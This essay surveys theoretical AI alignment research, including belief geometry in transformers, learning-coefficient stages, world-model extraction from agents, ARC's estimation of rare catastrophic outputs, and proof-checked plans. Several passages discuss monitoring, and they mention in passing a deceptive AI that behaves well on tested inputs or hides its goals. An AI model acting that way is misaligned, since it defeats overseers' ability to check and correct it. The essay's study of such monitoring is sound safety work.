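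Agency might have no single explanation, just as blueness has none. The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more strongly than red, whereas lapis lazuli is blue because sulphur in the stone absorbs orange light. Somebody in the early 1800s might have wanted a single theory of both.

A companion post, *Bunk in AF*, imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think that agent foundations contains some bunk and that experiments would improve part of it. Alice thinks there is a purely theoretical subject, regards failed attempts as normal at an early stage, and would be happy for some of them to leave the field and become empirical research. Bob thinks there is no such subject and wants to rescue the useful parts by making them empirical. Both reject the conclusion that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. Their agreement about the bunk is therefore very weak evidence of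 what either of them believes.

But a third person, Carol, could believe that a self-contained theory is possible and still want data to help her choose it. Geometry shows that her position makes sense. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry but not in other geometries. Each geometry is a self-contained network of proofs, and no measurement could refute its theorems. Physicists still needed observations to find out which geometry describes the space we live in.

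Carol could do something similar with agents. Suppose two theorists define "goal-directed" differently, and each proves many theorems. Carol applies both definitions to 100 trained systems, then blocks each system's usual way of finishing a task. Definition A counts 40 of the systems as goal-directed. Of these, 36 find another way to finish, compared with 6 of the other 60. Definition B also counts 40 as goal-directed, but 17 of those find another way, compared with 25 of the other 60, which is almost the same rate. The theorems all remain true, but anyone worried about AI systems that get around restrictions now has a good reason to work on definition A.

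A mathematically perfect definition of an agent could still be useless for Altair's own plans. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he says he wants to be able to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent, partly so that people can evaluate the safety of real systems.

Fernand0 accepts that data might show which parts of the theory are worth pursuing, but doesn't count that work as agent foundations. This preserves the dilemma by limiting the name to the pure theory. People who ask for more empirical grounding are usually talking about what researchers should work on now, while they are still choosing definitions.

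Another post in the sequence, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, gives an example from computer science that supports Carol. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as practical to solve if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. The post describes this as a very general fact about our universe, not a truth of pure mathematics. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps when n is only 10. One that takes 2^(n/1000) steps needs only 1,024 when n is 10,000, even though it does not run in polynomial time. Such algorithms rarely come up in practice, which is one reason polynomial time became an important concept. Experience helped people see that the concept was worth proving theorems about, although the proofs themselves need no data.

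The post also considers how to find out whether a theory of agency is possible. Its method comes from Immanuel Kant, who tried to show that every argument for God's existence must fail. He listed the possible concepts of God and argued that none contained enough for a proof. A critic of agent foundations would similarly list every level at which someone could define agency, from pure mathematics down to particular machines, and show that no definition has enough content to be useful. Nobody has done this. Until someone does, researchers can also study actual agents to find out whether they have enough in common for a general theory, much as people learned about blueness by studying the sky and the stone separately.

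## What have these theories predicted about trained networks?

Researchers have tested several theories on real networks. The prediction has to come before the measurement, because a researcher who looks inside the network first can usually find some description that fits the theory. Most papers publish a prediction and its result together, so readers can't check which came first, but they can check whether the prediction follows from the theory alone.

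Several of these theories describe how any system, not just an agent, learns or predicts, so they would apply equally to a network that only forecasts the weather.

### The geometry of an ideal observer's beliefs

Computational mechanics describes what an ideal observer must track to predict a process with hidden states. For example, a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the machine then prints a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the machine prints another 1, the observer knows the fixed 0 comes next.

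In symbols, the belief η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After the machine prints x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = η·T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η·T(x)),

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the machine prints x and moves from one given state to another. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The beliefs that an observer can reach form a pattern in this triangle, which for some processes is an intricate fractal.

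The theory predicts that a network trained only to predict the next symbol will carry this pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. This is not obvious, because predicting one symbol doesn't require all the distinctions in the pattern. For example, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after a 1 followed by a 0, but in the second case the observer knows that the next digit isn't the random one. The observer's beliefs in the two cases differ only in what they imply about later digits.

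Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They chose a process whose beliefs form a fractal, which they could calculate without the network. They then fitted a plane through the network's 64-dimensional activations so that each input landed as close as possible to its calculated belief, and they found the fractal. A plane fitted to 20% of the inputs also put the remaining 80% in roughly the right places. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, as they would have if the original test had failed.

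In another process, many different beliefs imply the same next symbol. Distances between the beliefs matched distances in the activations with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, while distances between next-symbol predictions matched with an R² of only 0.31. But the pattern was missing from the network's last layer, and the researchers found it only by combining all the layers. They explain that the last layer can discard distinctions that no longer affect the next symbol. This is plausible, but the theory had not specified which layers to examine, so this part is closer to an explanation fitted to the result than to a prediction.

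In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later refined the theory to account for the limits of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. The refined theory predicted the attention patterns as well as the geometry. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in older kinds of network too, so the geometry isn't unique to transformers.

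Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test between two competing predictions in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the data labelled the parts. Each process needs three numbers to describe its state. An observer could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well.

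The researchers predicted that networks would use the smaller representation. During training, the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, whereas it would have been 135 if the network had tracked every combination. The main network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the larger representation in full, but a network with 480 gave similar results. Even when the processes were not quite independent, so that tracking them separately made the predictions worse, networks began with the smaller representation and added dimensions later.

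### Beliefs about interacting machines

*Transformers learn factored representations* studies processes that have no goals. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) moved closer to agents by studying two machines that respond to each other's outputs. They predicted that a transformer trained on the joint output would encode a separate belief about each machine and use both to make its predictions.

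Researchers could read both beliefs off the network with an R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these beliefs, they replaced its encoded belief about one machine with the belief that would fit a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those an ideal observer would make with the new belief. The predictions would not have changed if the encoded belief had been an unused by-product of training. The method did not work on every process, so the hypothesis does not yet hold in general.

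Ehrlich and colleagues call these machines agents, but each one is only a table of probabilities for responding to inputs and updating a memory, and it doesn't need a goal. They also prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two such machines in a feedback loop, so finding two parts in a network's activations can't show that the data came from two agents in the usual sense. The experiment supports a theory of prediction, which might later help people study how networks represent agents.

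### From toy data to language models and ordinary text

The networks in these experiments had been trained only on the output of one artificial process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models develop the same geometry while reading a prompt. They gave six open models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. At the best layer, the R² for the beliefs was between 0.83 and 0.99.

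These figures are less impressive than they look, because in three of the four families of processes the researchers could decode beliefs surprisingly well even from sequences in which each symbol depended on at most the one before it. The extra accuracy on the real sequences is better evidence, since it tended to be larger for processes where the theory implied a larger difference. In one family, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief exactly, so the experiment could not distinguish the two, and the theory correctly implied there would be no difference.

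Inserting a different belief into a model also moved its predictions towards the ones that belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. But a belief includes the next-symbol probabilities, which alone may have produced the effect. The researchers also picked processes that the models could already predict well. The result therefore supports the theory for selected artificial sequences, but doesn't show how much of a model's processing of normal text works this way.

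In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid an artificial process in prose. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. After each word fragment, the process had a 95% chance of keeping the same direction and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new network on about 100 million fragments of this text and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer.

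The R² was only 0.49. A control network, trained on text that jumped between the eight directions without following a ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the R² therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the directions follow each other. As the theory implies, this difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

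Jerpelea also expected the network to arrange the eight directions themselves in a ring. A ring did appear in the average activations, but it came from traces of the previous direction and disappeared once Jerpelea removed them. A different analysis then found a ring that accounted for 38% of the variation, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. This would be an unlikely coincidence, but the analysis came after a simpler one had failed, so the result needs to be replicated on new data.

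### Learning from random computation

The theory behind AIXI describes a learner that considers every program that might have produced its data. If that theory is relevant to practical learning, a network might learn something useful from the output of random computations. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem trained a model on random noise that had been passed through randomly configured neural networks. The model could then predict various kinds of real data to some extent, and it improved with scale. When Bloem trained it further on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than a model that started from scratch.

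Some people who work on universal induction see this as evidence that language models approximate universal induction when they learn from a prompt. The result supports the idea that computations of all kinds share structure worth learning. But a model could also benefit from learning to copy or to notice repetition, which many other theories of learning would also predict. Bloem did not test whether the model weighs programs by their length, as AIXI does. The experiment also involves no actions or goals, so it supports at most the predictive half of AIXI.

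### Stages of training

Singular learning theory, which Timaeus uses, predicts when a network will change rather than what it will represent. Many settings of a network's weights can give almost the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of such settings shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the lowest loss nearby.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below 0.01 when w is within 0.1 of zero and below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01, so a loss limit 100 times stricter shrinks the range tenfold. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range shrinks only by a factor of about three. In general, the volume of weight settings with extra loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient, equal to 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A low coefficient means the network's behaviour depends less on the exact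 settings, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, showed how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against this kind of simplicity. After n examples it favours the region of settings with the lowest value of approximately

F = n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the region's average loss per example. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.45 and a coefficient of 50. After 1,000 examples the scores are about 569 and 795, so the learner favours A. After 10,000 they are about 5,092 and 4,961, so it favours B. The switch comes at around 7,100 examples. The theory therefore predicts that learning can go through stages, with simple solutions giving way to more accurate and more complicated ones.

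Developers do not train networks by Bayes' rule, so applying this to real training is a conjecture. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues tested it on a network small enough to analyse mathematically. They worked out its possible solutions, which look like regular polygons, and found that ordinary training also moved from solutions with high loss and low complexity to ones with low loss and high complexity. It would have counted against the conjecture if training had jumped between the polygons in no particular order.

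Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues applied the coefficient to small transformers in 2024. They estimated it throughout training and used the curve's shape to divide training into stages. In a small language model, these stages matched changes they could observe separately. The network first learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later a mechanism for continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Nothing guaranteed that a purely geometric measurement would match changes in behaviour. But the researchers had to examine the network to learn what had changed. The coefficient also fell in some stages, so training does not always increase complexity.

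Falling complexity and disappearing solutions are harder to predict. Researchers had already noticed that some transformers first learn a general method and later replace it with one specialised to their training tasks. In 2025 Liam Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues explained this by the same trade-off, since the specialised method is more accurate on those tasks but more complex. Although the explanation came after the observation, their measurements of complexity still tested it, because the general method could have turned out to be more complex.

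None of this depends on whether the network is an agent. It could still help with alignment if developers could use changes in the coefficient to detect when a network had acquired a new ability they should investigate.

### When must two minds share a concept?

Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the idea that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

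- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, one observation gives no further information about the others.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature is their standard example. You can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any large chunk of it. Once you know the temperature, the exact positions of the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in a distant chunk.

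The main theorem is about translation. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's latent, whichever latent the AI uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural.

Redundancy is necessary because the AI could use X₁ itself as its latent, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. It could equally use X₂. The person's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Redundancy is also sufficient, because anything that can be worked out from either observation alone is information the two share, and the AI's latent must contain all shared information.

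The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. If every bias was equally likely at first, the two majorities differ only about 2% of the time. Each batch therefore almost determines the majority, and by the theorem the bias must almost determine it too.

This is still weak as a prediction about networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that networks develop similar internal representations and that people can graft parts of one network onto another. But this evidence came before the theorem and helped motivate it. It would also fit almost any theory in which good models of the same world resemble each other.

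To test the theorem properly, researchers would train several networks on data with a known natural latent until the networks predict equally well, then check whether the latent can be computed from each network's representations. If it could not, the theorem would still be true, but real networks would not meet its conditions. A positive result would not solve the practical problem, because the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be too complicated for anyone to find.

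The programme has also had to correct a proof. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that when the data only partly determine a latent, replacing it with a fresh random draw based on the data approximately preserves its redundancy. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong, and Lorell then proved a similar result using a different measure of approximation. The translation theorem does not need this step. It is mildly encouraging that other people read the proof closely enough to find the mistake within a few months.

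### World models in capable agents

The most direct predictions about agents concern what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach. They assume that on every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices then determine an estimate p̂ of the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given outcome, with an error of at most

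√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501.

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3. The robot can succeed in two ways: it can press a green button and then open the door on at most k of its next 100 pushes, or press a red button and then open it on more than k of them. A capable robot presses red when k is small and switches to green at k = 30, the smallest k for which green is more likely to succeed. The switch between k = 29 and k = 30 gives an estimate of 29.5/100, or 0.295, without anyone looking inside the robot.

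The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are always optimal. They also point out that "contains" means only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, its mean error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600.

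This is weaker evidence about trained networks than it first appears, because the agents planned with an explicit world model that the researchers had built in. The experiment showed that the method could recover a model already known to be there, but it did not test whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, ran that test in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026). Their agents learned only values, which are estimates of how much future reward an action will bring. Normally one calculates values from the rewards and from where each action leads. Letcher and colleagues instead started from the agent's values and the rewards, and searched for the world in which the two would be consistent. Values for one goal are often not enough to identify that world. In a maze, two squares may be equally far from the exit and so have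 the same value, which leaves it unclear which one an action leads to. With values for several goals, one can tell the squares apart.

Their theory for continuous worlds requires goals that cover the whole space. In practice, four goals were enough for a simulated arm with two joints. The agent's value estimates were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. The researchers then used the extracted model to plan new behaviour, and the plans worked almost perfectly in the real simulation. They worked even for reaching a target speed, although the agent had trained only on reaching positions. If the agent had learned nothing general about the arm, these plans should have failed.

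Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This makes it unlikely that the model is an artifact of the extraction method. The success with four goals goes beyond what the theory predicted, though, and the researchers offer an explanation only as a hypothesis for future work.

Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents to drive a car out of a valley, one with goals about position and the other with goals about speed. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. They take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can learn similar models. Some of the shared error might instead come from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

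*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random or can't observe everything. For agents that choose at random, the guarantee is weaker and requires δ to be below 1/2. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, an agent foundations group, and is building on a result from Google DeepMind.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume good performance on every goal. It proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal, because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each step of a task does less than 1% as well as possible over 500 steps. The original proof still holds because it needs good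 performance on only a small set of goals, but it no longer supports broad claims about everything an agent knows.

Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for one action and outcome at a time. With δ at 0.04, p at 0.5 and goals of 50 steps, the error is at most about 0.02, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check what an agent has learned about events that people have already measured.

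The most serious limitation for alignment is that these methods recover an agent's model of the world from its goals, so they assume people know those goals. Richens and colleagues give the agent a goal and rely on it to pursue that goal competently. Letcher and colleagues need the rewards as well as the values. An AI that secretly pursued something else could make choices that gave a false picture of what it knew. People worried about a dangerous AI would usually still have to work out its goals.

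## What would count as a tool that engineers can use?

The most practical standard is that a theory succeeds when people who build or check AI systems can run a tool derived from it. They don't need to understand the theory, just as drivers can use satellite navigation without understanding relativity. Kosoy hopes to derive interpretability tools from her theory, and researchers can already run Timaeus's complexity measurement on small networks. ARC has stated most precisely how good its tool has to be.

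The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers might use such an estimate. They would build a detector, made of AI systems, that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Then they would search for inputs that make the model set off the detector, and train the model until it stops. For this they need to know how often the detector would go off. They could run the model on random inputs and count, but if a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly show none.

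Somebody who knew the model's structure could estimate the probability of a catastrophe with far fewer runs. Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. The result is reliable only if the explanation of the model's structure is correct. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

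ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations, which might be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would turn the explanation into a number. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, says an engineer could use this tool to ask how likely it is that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. The answer should jump when the model begins a takeover, though the engineer would never learn from the tool that the model was "trying" to take over.

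### The sampling yardstick

An average over N random samples has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the network's outputs. If σ is 2, an estimate from 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.02, and halving that error takes 40,000 samples.

ARC conjectures that explanations can always do at least as well for the same computing cost, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every tolerance ε, the method may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and

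(its squared error) ≤ ε²·σ².

With ε = 0.01, the method gets the time of 10,000 runs and must come within about σ/100, just as sampling does.

The method must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimates must never depend on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimated average of about 1. If a mechanistic method has only a crude explanation that predicts an average of 0, its estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the explanation implies a 1 on any other input. This estimate looks unreasonable for an ordinary network, but a deceptive AI could behave well on every input that people test.

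Such a method could be at least as accurate as sampling. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a rough analysis predicts 50%. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten bits affect the output, the method can try all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact average. Ten thousand random samples would still leave an error of about 0.005.

An explanation could be useless because it just contains the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires a single explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, to work for randomly chosen questions. Engineers must also be able to find the explanation. ARC hopes that a program could build it during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

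Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, σ is about 0.001, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.00001, ten times the true probability. A method that always answered "zero" would be more accurate than sampling but useless. With 100 million samples, the standard error is only a tenth of the probability, so this method would fail to match sampling, but developers could then just use sampling. In response to this problem, ARC further conjectures that a method that matches sampling on every network should greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

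### Results on random networks

In 2025 ARC matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It then moved on to networks with random weights, which every network has before training. The main result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026).

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each neuron adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer. In the main experiments, the neuron then replaces a negative total with zero. If a single neuron's total follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives its exact average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would be off by about 0.006. Deeper in the network, the totals depend on each other and no longer quite follow bell curves, so the formula fails.

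Wu and colleagues deal with this by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how neurons vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from the bell curve. Without running the network on any input, the method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, and ends with an estimate of the average output.

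On networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a network of width n at any fixed depth, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach a sufficiently small error. The proof ignores constant factors and assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total input, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be for the method to beat sampling.

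The cumulant method did especially well on rare events, which matter most to ARC. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that.

Theoretical analysis of the errors led to two corrections in this program, and when Wu and colleagues removed the corrections, the squared error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. Dewey complained in 2017 that he knew of no complete set of axioms that had helped anyone design a real AI system. The theory here is much narrower than those he had in mind, but it did determine how to write working code.

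Engineers have little reason to use that code yet. It often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers counted arithmetic operations in their comparison and have not optimised the rest. When they used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate one 16 neurons wide, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Trained networks are much harder

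The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the method each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method would ignore them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested how well it understands trained networks using very small ones, which it released in *AlgZoo* as a challenge to other researchers. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes a list of two numbers. ARC's researchers needed only a handful of calculations to work out from its weights that it should fail on about one list in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters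 that takes a list of three numbers, and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as they could by sampling.

The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and is right on 95.3% of lists of ten numbers. They found that some of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out, and they used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons remain unexplained, and the researchers could not turn what they knew into an estimate of accuracy that competes with sampling. They would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough. For now, an engineer can estimate the accuracy by running the network on 10,000 random lists, with an error of about 0.2 percentage points.

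There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that weights alone are enough. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two equally long programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart, however differently the originals worked. If somebody scrambled a network this way, analysing the finished weights could be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. According to the same essay, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate.

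### A contest in which sampling could win

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned its test of estimation methods into a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants wrote programs that estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC predicted that the best possible methods would avoid sampling entirely, but the rules allowed any method.

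In Phase 1 the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. ARC already knew that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32.

The organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep for Phase 2 to make methods like ARC's more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). This worked, and in September 504aldo, a contestant in about tenth place, reported in *Everything we tried* (2026) that a version of the third-order method beat sampling about 200-fold.

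The reason is probably the ratio of depth to width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, for L hidden layers, width n and cumulants up to order K. The ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so for K = 3 the conjectured bound is 512 times lower in Phase 2. The four-layer networks in the original paper, where the method already worked well, also had a ratio of 1/64. The change was a sensible way to attract useful entries, but success in Phase 2 doesn't overturn the result of Phase 1.

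The contest's numerical score also rewarded good engineering that adds nothing to anyone's understanding of networks. After three improvements in accuracy, 504aldo made every further gain by reducing the amount of arithmetic. The share of the budget used fell from a half to a quarter, which nearly halved the score (lower is better), but the error stayed the same. A more interesting result came from one of the earlier improvements, which halved the error. 504aldo found that most of the useful fourth-order information could be reconstructed from second-order cumulants with a single number per layer. Nobody yet knows why this works, so the contest has given theorists a precise new problem. Anthropic's Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code under human direction. ARC had hoped for this kind of help, since AI systems are good at improving a well-defined score.

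### Safeguarded AI: a proof before the plan runs

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wants a different tool, which would check a proof that an AI's plan is safe before anyone carries it out. He described an early version of the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In 2024 he noted that the thesis for Safeguarded AI, his programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had largely superseded that draft, though he still counts the newer programme as the same general kind of design.

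The draft has three main parts. With help from AI, people write a world model, which is a formal description of how the relevant parts of the world behave, and a specification of what must not happen. A checker then tries to establish that the AI's policy very probably meets the specification in every world the model allows. As in infra-Bayesianism, the world model can leave some things unspecified.

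Suppose an AI controls the gate of a reservoir that holds 700 units of water and floods the valley above 1,000. According to the world model, between 50 and 80 units flow in each hour, and the AI plans to release 60. In the worst case the level rises by 20 units an hour, to 940 after 12 hours, so the checker can certify the plan for those 12 hours. If a storm brings 100 units an hour, the level reaches 1,180 and the valley floods despite the valid proof, because the world model's inflow range was wrong.

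With this design, nobody has to trust the AI that finds the plan. AI may speed up the checker's search, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof. The hard parts are now the model and the specification. Davidad has to assume that science can produce a model that is accurate enough and that people understand, and that people can list features of the world such that avoiding them would keep humanity safe. He argues that the list need not capture everything people value, and compares it to laws, which have reduced harm by clearly prohibiting some bad acts.

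He also thinks that if one of his assumptions is false, developers will find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible if the checker is too slow, because the developers would never get a proof. It is less plausible if the world model is wrong, since in the reservoir example developers could not learn about the storm from the proof.

One commenter suggested a quick test of whether a set of possible worlds can be broad enough to rule out dangerous plans and still narrow enough to allow useful ones. If it can, a toy example should show it. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. If success means producing something engineers can use, the approach could also succeed in stages. A checker for reservoirs or power grids would count as a tool as long as the engineers who run them trusted the model, even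 if nobody could ever write a model of the whole world.

### What funders pay for

Funders also set standards that researchers need to meet to keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped pay for the paper by Wu and colleagues, so at least one public funder has supported theory about networks that no company would deploy.

ARC's own contest shows how the terms of a payment affect the research. Of the $100,000 in Phase 2 prizes, $80,000 goes to the three best scores, whatever the method. The other $20,000 goes to the entry that most advances ARC's research on estimating without sampling, judged by both its score and its written explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* observes that prizes for scores reward contestants for keeping their methods private, while prizes for contributions reward publishing. A leaderboard can therefore show that a better method exists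 without other researchers learning how it works. One contestant in Phase 1 counted 864 submissions that had scored better than their own, almost none of which came with a public explanation.

### Is it fair to judge theory by use?

ARC's experience is some evidence that a practical target helps theorists. By its own account, ARC had no benchmark before 2025 for deciding when a method was good enough. It introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 but discovered the details that made the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling.

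Researchers risk perfecting a tool for the systems they can measure that doesn't work on the systems they worry about. ARC could spend years improving its results on random networks without getting any closer to a tool for trained ones. Its plan also needs a way to handle real-world data and a definition of good behaviour to train towards, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has spent very little time on either. There may be good reasons to leave them until later, but one would also expect ARC to put them off when it can measure progress on only one part of its plan.

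Requiring theories to produce working tools quickly would also have excluded some excellent ones. Shannon's 1948 proof of the limit for noisy channels gave engineers no practical code that came near it. They first came close in 1993, with turbo codes. But the limit was useful long before then, because engineers could compare any code with it and see how much room for improvement was left.

Defenders of ARC's approach can reply that a stated benchmark at least lets people tell when a programme is failing. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, and he is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. Altair, by contrast, expected that he might need several more years to produce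 a testable theory. Outsiders can also judge ARC easily by checking whether anyone has met the challenge of the 432-parameter network.

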